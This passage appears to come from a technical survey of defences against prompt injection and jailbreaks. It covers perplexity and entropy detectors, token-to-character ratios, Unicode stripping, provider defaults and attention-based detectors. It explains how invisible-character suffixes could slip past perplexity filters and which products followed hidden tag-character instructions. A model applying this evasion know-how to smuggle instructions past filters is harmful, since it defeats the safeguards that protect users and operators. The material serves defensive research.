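The 18 manuscripts and two of the court cases certainly used white or tiny text. Many of the résumés did too, but Zhang and colleagues don't give separate totals for each hiding method. Only the phishing campaign, which was not an attempt to instruct a language model, is known to have used invisible characters.

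White text is popular partly because anyone with a word processor can produce it. It may also seem more common than it is, because it is easier to discover than invisible characters. It can leave a gap on a printed page, as it did in Connecticut, and a web search can find its wording. A few invisible characters leave no gap, and a search for ordinary phrases would miss a message encoded in them.

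None of the attacks documented here used a perturbation tuned by automated search, in text or in pixels. Zhang and colleagues looked for such text among the flagged résumés and found only readable keywords and instructions. Most website authors whose injections Google found also did not use the advanced methods from recent research. This is reasonable evidence that such attacks were uncommon in those places, but the searches were better suited to finding readable text. The model that checked the résumés could have dismissed a meaningless string as a file-conversion error, and a count of hidden text can't reveal small changes to the pixels of a photograph.

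## Perplexity as a warning sign

A search for readable hidden text can miss strings that mean nothing to a person, such as adversarial suffixes or long runs of invisible characters. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and it can reveal some of these strings because people rarely write anything like them. In 2023 tests, perplexity filters caught nearly all the adversarial suffixes. The filters do much worse against newer attacks written in fluent language, and in theory a long invisible suffix could also have a perplexity similar to that of ordinary text.

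### From token probabilities to one score

As a language model processes a text, it gives every token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of t tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₜ,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₜ) / t).

An equivalent method is to multiply the probabilities, divide 1 by the result and take the t-th root. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "The dog barked loudly" the probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1. Their product is 1 in 10,000, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 10,000, which is 10. On average, the text is as surprising as if each token were one of ten equally likely options. If a random word fragment with a probability of 0.00001 replaced "loudly", the perplexity would rise to 100.

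High perplexity doesn't show that a text is harmful, or even that its meaning is unusual. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137 and "This film is bad" 237. With the typo "goodd", the first sentence scores 1,045. Homoglyphs raise perplexity in much the same way. *SilverSpeak* (2024) explains that tokenizers usually split a word with mixed alphabets into more tokens, each less likely than the original. An invisible character inside a word should have the same effect. A filter strict enough to flag one such character would therefore also flag many spelling mistakes.

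According to *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), perplexity scores from different models are not comparable. One reason is that perplexity is averaged over tokens, so it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. If a text has a total probability of 1 in 10,000, its perplexity is 10 when split into four tokens but 100 when split into two. Developers therefore have to set a new threshold for each model. Perplexity usually can't be computed for altered photographs, because most vision-language models assign probabilities only to text tokens.

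### Whole texts, windows and single tokens

The simplest filter computes one perplexity for the whole text, so a long harmless passage can hide a short strange string. Suppose a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 5,000 follows a 20-token request with a perplexity of 20. Averaging the logarithms over all tokens gives a perplexity of about 316. If the request had 180 tokens instead, the result would be only about 35.

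A windowed filter reduces this dilution by dividing the text into short pieces, often of 10 or 20 tokens, and using the highest score among them. A piece that covers only the suffix scores 5,000 however long the request is. But a long text contains many pieces, and an unusual name or a formula may push any one of them over the threshold. The best window size also depends on the attack. A window much longer than the strange string includes ordinary tokens that lower its score, while a single odd word can give a very short window a high score.

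Token-level methods try to identify which tokens are suspicious. In *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) combine each token's probability with information about its neighbours. Isolated improbable tokens are common in normal writing, but several in a row are more likely to be part of an attack. The method can display its results as a heatmap over the text, so a reviewer can see which part was flagged.

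### Long suffixes and short messages

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, ran one of the first perplexity tests on adversarial suffixes. They used a published search program to attack the open model Vicuna 7B with 67 harmful requests. In 50 hours on one graphics processor, the program produced 1,407 prompts, each a request plus a suffix. They then computed the perplexity of each prompt with GPT-2.

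Nearly 90% of the prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. The rest included the starting points of the search, in which the suffix was still a row of 20 exclamation marks. These had a perplexity below 18 and didn't work as attacks. All the other prompts were above 200.

A threshold alone still caused too many false alarms. Alon and Kamfonas also scored about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven sources, and some had a perplexity ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases from a conversation, especially ones with foreign words, formulas, code, misspellings or unusual symbols. GPT-2 could not compute a perplexity for some one-word messages, such as "yes" and "continue", because they had no earlier token from which to predict the word.

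Length helps to separate these messages from attacks. A suffix attack is long because it contains a complete request as well as the suffix, whereas many of the harmless prompts with very high scores were short. Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a message, so one improbable token can give a short message a high score, but a long message needs many. For example, a four-token message has a perplexity of about 300 if three tokens have a probability of 1 in 20 and the fourth has a probability of 1 in a million. If the message instead has 39 tokens with a probability of 1 in 20 and the same rare token, its perplexity is about 26.

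Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on two numbers, perplexity and length in tokens. The classifier combined many small decision trees to learn which pairs of values indicated an attack. They rated it with the F2 score,

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R),

where P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the detection rate. This formula penalises a missed attack more than a false alarm.

| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2, suffix attacks only |
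|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The classifier based on perplexity and length caught 355 of the 359 attack suffixes in the test set that were of the kind that work, but none of the 23 jailbreaks that people had written in ordinary language. Its scores imply at most a few false alarms among about 26,000 harmless test prompts.

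The classifier succeeded partly because the attacks were so uniform. All the suffixes came from one program with its default settings, so the classifier may have learned the typical length of that program's output. Alon and Kamfonas also note that their harmless prompts did not cover the full range of real use.

### False alarms on ordinary requests

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) measured the false alarms of plain perplexity filters more directly in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, another early test, which used five open models with about 7 billion parameters each. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix, so that the filter would pass all of these requests. They then added optimized 20-token suffixes. A filter that scored the whole text let through at most 1% of the attacks on any model,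 and one that scored 10-token windows let through none.

On AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions, the whole-text version of the filter flagged 6.3% on average and the windowed version 8.9%. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5% for ChatGLM to 16.2% for Guanaco. AdvBench consists mostly of short, plain English sentences, which probably made the threshold too strict for normal requests.

Jain and colleagues consider such rates unacceptable if the service rejects every flagged message. They suggest applying other defences to those messages, or using the scores to find users who repeatedly attempt attacks.

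The researchers were more optimistic about defending against attackers who know of the filter. When the search also aimed for low perplexity, the windowed filter still caught about 80% of the attacks, and jailbreaks succeeded less often. The researchers attributed this to the weakness of the search methods then available for text. Newer methods have since produced suffixes that are both effective and fluent, so the 2023 results are no longer a good guide to what a determined attacker can do.

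### Emails, code and links

Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter as a defence against prompt injection. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe attacks that use an email or calendar entry to try to make Gemini send private information to an attacker. The filter scored only the retrieved content, where the attacker could have placed instructions.

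When the perplexity filter's threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless content, the best attack on Gemini 2.0 still succeeded in more than 90% of cases. Two of the three attack methods wrote their instructions in natural language, which did not markedly raise perplexity. Shi and colleagues expected the filter to be useful only against the third, which added seemingly random tokens.

In earlier tests on Gemini 1.5, the perplexity filter caught 75% of random-token attacks on the smaller Flash model and 68% of those on Pro, with a false positive rate of at most 1%. Among the window sizes compared, 20 tokens worked best, detecting 81% of attacks with no false alarms and 90.5% at a false positive rate of 0.5%. These results are good, but detection was less complete than in 2023, even though the attacks still contained text that no person would write.

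Shi and colleagues warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. One threshold and window size may therefore not suit all topics. This is a serious problem for an assistant that reads emails or web pages, because harmless emails and pages are full of links and often contain code. A false positive rate measured on ordinary emails is a poor estimate of the rate on a programmer's inbox.

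Extra processing is less of an obstacle. The filter may need almost none, because a service can often use the token probabilities that the model already computes.

### Small rises that add up

A fluent suffix may not contain any sharply improbable passage but still make the model slightly less certain over many tokens. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) present a detector that accumulates these small differences. It uses entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token before that token appears:

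H = −Σ p(w) ln p(w), summed over all tokens w in the vocabulary.

If two tokens are equally likely and all others impossible, the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. With 1,000 equally likely tokens, it is about 6.9. Perplexity, by contrast, depends on the probability of the token that actually comes next.

The detector first needs to know what is normal for a given service. It computes the entropies over the system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions that come before every user's message. From these it takes the median, μ, and a measure of spread, σ, which is 1.4826 times the median distance from μ. It then converts each entropy in the user's message to

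Z = (H − μ) / σ,

so that a positive value means more uncertainty than usual. Finally, it keeps a running total,

W = max(0, previous W + Z),

which starts at 0 and can't fall below it. If the total reaches a chosen threshold, the detector raises an alarm. This kind of running total, called CUSUM, dates from the 1950s.

Suppose that μ is 2, σ is 1 and the threshold is 3.

| Token | Entropy H | Z | Running total W |
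|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

The alarm comes at the sixth token, although no single Z is above 1.5. The total was last 0 at the third token, so the estimated start of the suffix is the fourth.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on six open models, using 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts for each. The attacks came from five families of automated methods, most of them designed to produce fluent text. The harmless prompts were multilingual questions and general instructions, selected to have the same spread of perplexity as the fluent attacks.

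| Model | AUROC, whole-text perplexity | AUROC, best windowed perplexity | AUROC, entropy detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Whole-text perplexity did about as well as guessing because of how the researchers selected the harmless prompts, so its score of 0.46 on LLaMA-2-7B doesn't show how it would perform on everyday messages. The comparison with windowed perplexity is more informative. The entropy detector clearly beat windowed perplexity on three models, roughly tied with it on two and did worse on Vicuna-7B.

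The advantage also comes more from the running total than from entropy. On LLaMA-2-7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues applied the same running total to the surprise of each actual token, −ln p, which perplexity averages. This reached an AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.878 for entropy. Using only the highest value gave 0.783 for surprise and 0.706 for entropy. Averaging surprise, as perplexity does, evidently discards useful information. The researchers still preferred entropy because the system prompt provides a natural baseline for it.

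The detector was good at locating the suffix. On LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of its alarms occurred inside a suffix and the rest on harmless prompts. None occurred in the request before a suffix. For windowed perplexity, 17% to 46% of alarms fell clearly inside the suffix, depending on the window size.

The detector also handled unusual harmless text better than windowed perplexity did. When the researchers chose harmless prompts with about three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks, the detector's average AUROC across the six models rose slightly, from 0.87 to 0.88, while that of windowed perplexity fell from 0.83 to 0.80.

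The detector's advantage shrank on unfamiliar kinds of attack. The researchers set the threshold without one family of attacks, then tested the detector on that family. Its average F1 score, which weights false alarms and missed attacks more evenly than F2, was between 0.45 and 0.49, compared with 0.47 to 0.51 for windowed perplexity. Both scores are low partly because each test had far fewer attacks than harmless prompts. The near-tie suggests that the detector's better results in the main test depended on having examples of each kind of attack.

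False alarms also remained frequent. In a separate experiment on LLaMA-2-7B, the detector caught 84% of attacks at the threshold with the best F1 score, but it also flagged 29% of harmless prompts. Windowed perplexity caught 82% and flagged 37%. Alshaalan and Rodrigues therefore recommend the detector as a first check, for example to choose which messages a guard model should examine. The detector needs token probabilities, which many commercial APIs don't provide. They tested it only on suffixes that followed a user's request, not on instructions inside a web page or email.

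### A long invisible suffix could look ordinary

None of these experiments included invisible characters. In their last appendix, Gao and colleagues suggest that a perplexity filter might stop their invisible suffixes, but they didn't test one. There seems to be no published measurement of the perplexity of such suffixes. It may not be very high, even though the characters are rare.

Llama 2's tokenizer splits most variation selectors (240 of them) into four tokens each, one per byte. The first two bytes are always the same, the third has only four possible values, and the fourth has at most 64. A model that has learned this pattern can predict half the tokens with certainty.

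The following calculation is an idealization. Suppose the model has learned the byte pattern perfectly and considers all 240 selectors equally likely. The first two tokens of each selector then have a probability of 1, and the last two together have a probability of 1/240. Spread over four tokens, this gives

perplexity = 240^(1/4) ≈ 3.9.

The perplexity is the same for one selector or 800, and for random or tuned suffixes, because the model gives every sequence of the same length the same probability. With Llama 3.1, which uses only three tokens for most selectors, it would be 240^(1/3), or about 6.2.

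Such a suffix would make the whole prompt look more ordinary. A 20-token question with a perplexity of 50, followed by 800 of these selectors, would have a combined perplexity of about 4.0. The rows of exclamation marks in Alon and Kamfonas's experiment are a real example of a meaningless but predictable string, although they repeated exactly and random selectors do not.

A real model may have learned the pattern only partly. Suppose it gives each of the first two tokens a probability of 1/2 and spreads its probability evenly over the 64 possible values of each of the other two. The perplexity is then (2 × 2 × 64 × 64)^(1/4), or about 11, which could still pass as normal text. But if the model spread its probability evenly over all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary for every token, the perplexity would be 32,000 and any filter would flag the text.

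Perplexity may fall within a single suffix. A model that rarely encountered variation selectors in training could assign very low probability to the first few, then predict later ones better from the preceding text. A windowed filter might therefore catch the beginning of a suffix that a whole-text filter would miss. The entropy detector could also miss the later part. In the idealized case, entropy averages ln(240)/4, or 1.37 per token, so the running total would keep growing only if the median entropy of the system prompt were lower than that.

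One remedy is to compute perplexity per character instead of per token. An idealized selector then scores 240 regardless of how many tokens encode it, while "The dog barked loudly", which has 21 characters and a total probability of 1 in 10,000, scores only about 1.6. The closest published evidence comes from *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026), where a character-level filter calibrated on 735 real user prompts flagged every random string of visible characters from scripts such as Korean and Arabic. But a character-level filter would need different thresholds for different scripts, because a single Chinese character often carries as much information as an English word and so scores higher even in ordinary writing.

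## Length and character counts

A long invisible suffix may pass a perplexity filter, but it makes an input much longer than it appears on screen, so comparing the number of tokens with the number of visible characters reveals it. This comparison misses a single homoglyph or a short message hidden in a long document, and it can wrongly flag emoji and Indic scripts. Developers can also remove invisible characters before the model receives them. This does not require judging the sender's intent, but it may destroy evidence of an attack.

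### Four measurements of one question

A text's visible characters are those a reader sees, including spaces. Its stored characters are all its code points, whether or not they show on screen. Its tokens are the units the model receives. The ratio of tokens to visible characters is normally low because one token often covers several letters.

Suppose a question has 60 characters and becomes 15 tokens, a typical rate for English, and an attacker adds 800 variation selectors to it. At Llama 2's average of 3.93 tokens per selector, the selectors add about 3,144 tokens.

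| Quantity | Question alone | With 800 selectors |
|---|---|---|
| Visible characters | 60 | 60 |
| Stored characters | 60 | 860 |
| Tokens | 15 | 3,159 |
| Tokens per visible character | 0.25 | 52.7 |

A total of 3,159 tokens is not suspicious in itself. An English article of that length would have about 12,600 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, and people often paste such texts into a chatbot. A length limit that stopped the suffix would stop the article too. The ratio of tokens to visible characters separates them easily, because it is only 0.25 for the article. Gao and colleagues found that most selectors take three tokens with Llama 3.1, and the suffix would still raise the ratio to about 38 there.

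### A filter based on characters per token

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) tested a similar ratio, stored characters divided by tokens, as a detector of ciphered jailbreaks. A low value is suspicious because ciphered text breaks into many short tokens, since a tokenizer's long tokens represent common strings. In one example, GPT-4o's tokenizer split a 613-character passage into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a cipher replaced each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet, the passage took 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

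The researchers encoded nearly 20,000 English prompts in five ways, including backwards and in binary. With a threshold between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, depending on the tokenizer, the filter was at least 99.1% accurate for every encoding. It worked even on texts of about three tokens. Perplexity alone did not clearly separate the same groups of prompts. The filter also adds almost no computation, since the service has to tokenize the text anyway.

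All five encodings were visible. The question with the invisible suffix has 860 stored characters and 3,159 tokens, or 0.27 characters per token, so the basic filter should flag it easily. But the filter worked poorly on Chinese and Arabic, so Zychlinski and Kainan added a check with GPT-2's tokenizer, which often splits one character of these scripts into several byte tokens. Each of these tokens counts as at least one character when decoded separately, so their combined length exceeds that of the original text, whereas in English the two lengths are equal. Variation selectors also split into byte tokens, so a filter that exempts texts with this difference in length would probably exempt the invisible suffix too.

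### Missed attacks and false alarms

The following estimates assume four characters per token in English and about four tokens per invisible character. The filter flags any input with more than 0.35 tokens per visible character, or fewer than about 2.9 visible characters per token.

| Input | Tokens | Visible characters | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question with one homoglyph | 18 | 60 | 0.30 | Missed |
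| Question with 12 tag characters | 63 | 60 | 1.05 | Caught |
| Email with 12 tag characters | 1,548 | 6,000 | 0.26 | Missed |
| Long report with 800 selectors | 18,144 | 60,000 | 0.30 | Missed |
| Short greeting with a Welsh flag | 33 | 21 | 1.57 | Wrongly flagged |
| The word "Hindi" written in Hindi | 18 | 2 | 9.0 | Wrongly flagged |
| File fingerprint in source code | 40 | 64 | 0.63 | Wrongly flagged |

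A homoglyph splits one word into a few extra tokens, which hardly changes the ratio. In Graves's experiment, the 12 tag characters encode a short hidden instruction. The same instruction takes 96 characters in zero-width digits, but even at three tokens each, these would raise the email's ratio only to about 0.30.

The Welsh flag is one symbol on screen but seven stored characters: a black flag, five invisible tag letters that spell a region code, and an invisible end mark. The Hindi word has six stored characters that form two visible units. Both rows show the worst case, where the tokenizer splits everything into single bytes. Many tokenizers have tokens that cover several bytes for common emoji and Indic letters, so their ratios would be lower.

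Source code is hard to classify as a whole, because its ratio of characters to tokens depends on how the tokenizer handles indentation and symbols. Code also often contains images or keys written in Base64, which represents data as a long string of letters and digits. Base64 is one of the five encodings Zychlinski and Kainan designed their filter to catch, so harmless files could easily trigger the filter.

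A sliding window helps with long documents, as it does with perplexity. Zychlinski and Kainan demonstrated a five-token window that can find a short ciphered passage inside normal text. The same window should find a run of invisible characters in an email or report, but it would again raise more false alarms, for example from emoji and file fingerprints.

Counting invisible characters directly is often more precise. A program needs a list of them anyway to count the visible characters. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* describes a scanner for skills, the instruction files that give AI agents new abilities. The scanner gives a serious warning for more than 10 consecutive tag characters, or more than 100 scattered through a file. In two public collections of skills, it found mostly ordinary emoji and a few test cases for security scanners.

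This rule would catch the 12-character instruction in a document of any length, but not the single tag character inside "funding" in the phishing emails. Microsoft recommends treating even one tag character as a strong warning sign, apart from those in the three flags, because ordinary email rarely contains them. The same approach would not work for zero-width characters, because several languages use them in normal spelling. The token ratio remains useful for encodings that nobody has listed.

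Neither count reliably finds homoglyphs. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Deep Learning Architectures for Detecting Adversarial Attacks*, Kushnerov, Shevchuk and colleagues (2026) instead trained detectors of malicious prompts to read either words or individual characters. On clean text, the best word-based detector was 96.8% accurate and the best character-based one was 96.0% accurate. The character-based detector scored 0.98 for robustness to homoglyphs and 1.0 for odd spacing, while a transformer detector scored 0.61 on spacing. But on a separate collection of attacks, the character-based detector was only 55% accurate, which was still about 2.5 times the accuracy of the word-based ones.

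### When length distorts a test

Length can make a detector look much better than it is. In *PsychoPass*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) studied 7,525 conversations in which one model tried to jailbreak another over several turns. They embedded each message and treated each conversation as a path from one embedding to the next. Classifiers used the shape of this path to predict whether the attack had succeeded, with an AUROC of 0.991.

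Most of this result came from the number of turns. Successful attacks stopped after 3.3 turns on average, whereas failed ones continued to the limit of eight. Removing the number of turns from the classifiers' data made almost no difference, because the total length of the path gave them nearly the same information. Ozmen and Majumdar then compared only the first six turns of 2,926 conversations. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, so a much smaller signal remained once length was equal. The classifiers still did better than guessing with only the first two turns.

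The study compared successful attacks with failed ones, not with harmless conversations, and measured length in turns. The same problem can still affect tests on single messages. If researchers compare 15-token questions with 3,159-token versions of them, any score that rises or falls with length will separate the two perfectly. Such a difference may have improved the results of the classifier that Alon and Kamfonas trained on perplexity and length. The focus scores used to detect prompt injection also depend on prompt length. A better test would include harmless texts of about 3,159 tokens and random suffixes as long as the tuned ones.

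A detector may still use length when it is a real property of the attack. An invisible suffix of 800 selectors adds thousands of tokens in any test, whereas the length difference in *PsychoPass* came from the rule for ending conversations. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results both with and without equal lengths, since the difference between the two results shows how much the detector depends on length.

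### What normalization and stripping remove

Unicode normalization converts different encodings of equivalent text into a single form. For example, a file can store "é" as one code point or as "e" followed by a separate accent, and the NFC form turns the second version into the first. A stronger form, NFKC, also replaces many special versions of characters, such as full-width and bold mathematical letters, with plain ones.

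Neither form maps Cyrillic letters to Latin ones, because Unicode treats them as different letters. A separate table of look-alikes can do so, but applying it to all input would corrupt normal Russian text. Normalization also leaves zero-width spaces, tag characters and variation selectors in place. To strip them, a program has to delete every character on a chosen list. Security advice often uses "normalize" to mean stripping as well, so a developer who follows it by applying only NFKC may remain exposed.

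| Operation | Removes | Leaves | Legitimate text it damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFC | Alternative encodings of accented letters | Invisible characters and homoglyphs | Very little |
| NFKC | Also full-width and mathematical letters | Invisible characters and Cyrillic look-alikes | Superscripts: 2⁵ becomes 25 |
| Stripping tag characters | Messages and separators made of tags | Other invisible characters and homoglyphs | Flags of England, Scotland and Wales |
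| Stripping variation selectors | Suffixes made of selectors | Other invisible characters and homoglyphs | Some emoji styles and variants of Chinese characters |
| Stripping zero-width characters | Zero-width messages and separators | Tags, selectors and homoglyphs | Persian, Khmer and Indic text, and combined emoji |

AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* notes that stripping tag characters may turn the three flags into plain black ones, which matters little to most businesses. Removing zero-width characters is more serious because it can change spelling throughout a language, such as Persian. Graves therefore recommends targeting the patterns that hidden messages use. For example, Persian spelling never uses 96 zero-width characters in a row.

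AWS explains that Java stores each tag character as two halves, and deleting one character can bring two unpaired halves together to form a new one. Its Java code therefore repeats the deletion until the text stops changing and also removes any unpaired halves. Python does not combine halves this way, so one pass is enough.

### What providers do by default

Practice differs between companies and between products from the same company. GitHub states that it filters hidden characters from user input before passing it to Copilot cloud agent, its programming assistant. Its example is an HTML comment, which is made of ordinary characters that a browser doesn't display, so it is unclear from the statement which invisible Unicode characters the filter removes. AWS leaves the decision to its customers, who can add code that strips tag characters or set up a rule in its Bedrock Guardrails service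 that blocks messages containing them.

The blog Embrace The Red found that on 10 February 2026, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code consistently detected invisible tag characters and refused to follow instructions written in them, although an attack had worked about a week earlier. The blog could not determine whether this change was deliberate. At about the same time, Skills on the claude.ai website had no such protection.

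Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* reported in 2025 that OpenAI removes tag characters, while Claude, Gemini and Grok models interpret them. This would explain why, in Graves's tests, GPT-5.2 followed many messages written in zero-width characters but almost none written in tag characters. It also suggests that removing one kind of invisible character gives little protection against another.

Google declined to fix Gemini's vulnerability to ASCII smuggling in October 2025, according to the OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025). Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* reports that Grok and DeepSeek were also vulnerable, while ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot cleaned their input. In January 2026, FireTail (2026) found that instructions hidden in emoji worked on Gemini, and on Grok at the second attempt, but not on ChatGPT, Claude,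 DeepSeek or Meta's model. The test did not show whether those four products removed the characters or their models ignored the instructions.

A developer can't safely assume that a provider removes invisible characters, especially since a default can change within days.

### Removal or detection

If a program strips all 800 selectors, the model receives exactly the original question, and nobody has to decide whether the sender meant harm. A detector needs a threshold and will sometimes be wrong.

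If a safety filter checks the text before the program strips out invisible characters, the filter may miss a word that those characters split, and the model then receives the word whole. Microsoft therefore advises removing invisible characters before any filter searches for keywords and before an AI assistant receives an email.

But silently removing characters can hide an attempted attack. As trackr.live points out, the evidence is gone if a gateway normalizes a message before logging it. Microsoft noticed the phishing campaign because it was searching for tag characters. A system that only deleted them would have passed the clean word "funding" to its filters, but its operators might never have noticed the new technique.

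Services can combine the two by counting the invisible characters, keeping a protected copy of the original and sending only the cleaned text to the model. ActiveCampaign, the email-marketing platform that the phishers used, told Microsoft that its moderation gives the same result with or without invisible characters and also treats heavy use of them as suspicious. Blocking every message that contains them would be simpler, but it would also reject a harmless greeting with a Welsh flag emoji. Cleaning that greeting removes only the flag's design, and the service can still use the count to detect a sudden rise in invisible characters.

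## Attention patterns as a warning sign

A prompt injection in plain English contains no unusual characters and can be short, so character counts miss it, and its fluent wording gets it past most perplexity filters. Attention-based detectors instead measure how much attention the model gives to the instruction it should follow, and treat a drop as a sign that the model is following other text. This worked almost perfectly in early tests on short prompts, but it works much less well for agents that process long outputs from software tools. None of the studies discussed here reports a result for invisible characters.

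### The distraction effect

A model chooses the first token of its answer from what it has computed at the last position of the input. The attention weights of the last input token therefore show where the model gathers information just before it answers. In each attention head these weights add up to 1. For head h in layer l, the attention to the instruction is

A(l,h) = Σ αᵢ, summed over all tokens i of the instruction,

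where αᵢ is the weight that the last input token gives to token i. If the instruction has four tokens with weights of 0.20, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.15, then A is 0.60, and the remaining 0.40 goes to the data and to formatting tokens.

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) compares each head's total attention to the original instruction in Llama 3 8B on normal inputs and on inputs with an injection. In some heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, much of this attention moved to the injected instruction, which the paper calls the distraction effect. Kinds of attack that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the original instruction.

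This is only a correlation, but some evidence suggests that attention also plays a causal role. *Heads of Security* (2026) reports that learned gates on attention heads make models more robust to prompt injection, which would be surprising if the shift in attention were only a by-product.

### From 30 sentences to a focus score

Most heads do not show the effect clearly, so the detector, also called Attention Tracker, first has to find those that do. Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences to serve as normal data, under an instruction to say a certain word. For the attack data they added a simple command to each sentence, to ignore the instruction and say something else. They then kept every head for which

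(μN − kσN) − (μA + kσA) > 0.

Here μN and σN are the mean and standard deviation of the head's attention to the instruction on normal data, and μA and σA are the same quantities under attack. With the default k = 4, the two means must differ by more than four times the sum of the standard deviations.

| Head | Normal mean (SD) | Attack mean (SD) | Result for k = 4 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 (0.04) | 0.20 (0.03) | 0.12 | Yes |
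| 2 | 0.50 (0.08) | 0.30 (0.06) | −0.36 | No |
| 3 | 0.40 (0.02) | 0.15 (0.03) | 0.05 | Yes |

Head 2 loses attention under attack too, but its values vary too much to be reliable. The focus score is the average attention to the instruction over the heads that remain:

FS = (1/n) Σ A(l,h), summed over the n selected heads.

If a new email gives 0.25 in head 1 and 0.15 in head 3, its focus score is 0.20. The detector flags it because the score is below the threshold of 0.35. Another email with 0.58 and 0.38 has a focus score of 0.48 and passes. With perplexity, a high score is the warning sign instead.

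Hung and colleagues tested the method on five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. On Open-Prompt-Injection, a benchmark that combines tasks such as grammar correction and spam detection with injected ones, its AUROC was 0.99 or 1.00 for every model. On a set of prompts from the company deepset, it was between 0.97 and 0.99. Meta's Prompt-Guard, which classifies the text itself, scored 0.97 on the first set but only 0.75 on the second.

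The choice of heads strongly affects detection. For Llama 3 on the deepset prompts, averaging over all heads gave an AUROC of 0.82. Setting k to 4 kept about 0.3% of the heads, or roughly three of the model's 1,024, and raised the AUROC to 0.99. Setting k to 5 left only about one head, and the AUROC fell to 0.87.

The deepset collection contains no application instructions, so Hung and colleagues added one, again telling the model to say a certain word. This instruction resembles the sentences they had used to choose the attention heads. Other instructions, including meaningless ones, gave AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.97 on a small Qwen model, so the result doesn't depend entirely on this wording. But none of these prompts resembles the work of an assistant that searches a bank account or a mailbox.

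### Agents that use tools

Hung and colleagues concluded that the same heads work across datasets, so developers need to select them only once. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested this on the same five model families and added three benchmarks closer to the work of agents. AgentDojo hides injections in the results of tools that an agent calls during a task, such as banking or messaging software. InjecAgent also covers tool use, and LLMail-Inject contains attacks on a simulated email assistant, collected from a competition.

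| Test data | Attention Tracker, heads from synthetic sentences | Attention Tracker, heads from similar data | AttnDA, trained on synthetic sentences | AttnDA, trained on similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

The figures are AUROCs averaged over the five models. Kawasaki and Lee propose AttnDA as a replacement for the original method. They reproduced the excellent result on short prompts, but on AgentDojo the original method did little better than guessing. Individual models varied widely around that average, from 0.39 for Qwen2 to 0.83 for Gemma 2.

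Kawasaki and Lee attribute this partly to the length and structure of tool outputs. AgentDojo inputs are much longer than the deepset prompts, and in Llama 3 the focus scores of harmless and attacked inputs largely overlapped. Hung and colleagues had found that longer data lowered the focus score only slightly, but they had not tested agents. Length may not be the only cause, since an agent that has to find an account number in a list of transactions needs to attend to the data even when nobody is attacking it. Kawasaki and Lee did not vary length and structure separately, so their results can't show which matters more.

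The other cause is that some heads give the instruction a larger share of their attention under attack. In Qwen2 on AgentDojo, 41.7% of heads did so. Attention Tracker discards these heads because it selects only heads whose attention to the instruction falls. Discarding them makes almost no difference on deepset and LLMail-Inject, where attention to the instruction falls in nearly all the heads that help separate attacks from harmless inputs.

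AttnDA uses every head and gives each one a weight, following a statistical method that Ronald Fisher published in 1936. Apart from a small correction for stability, the weight is

w = (μA − μN) / (σA² + σN²),

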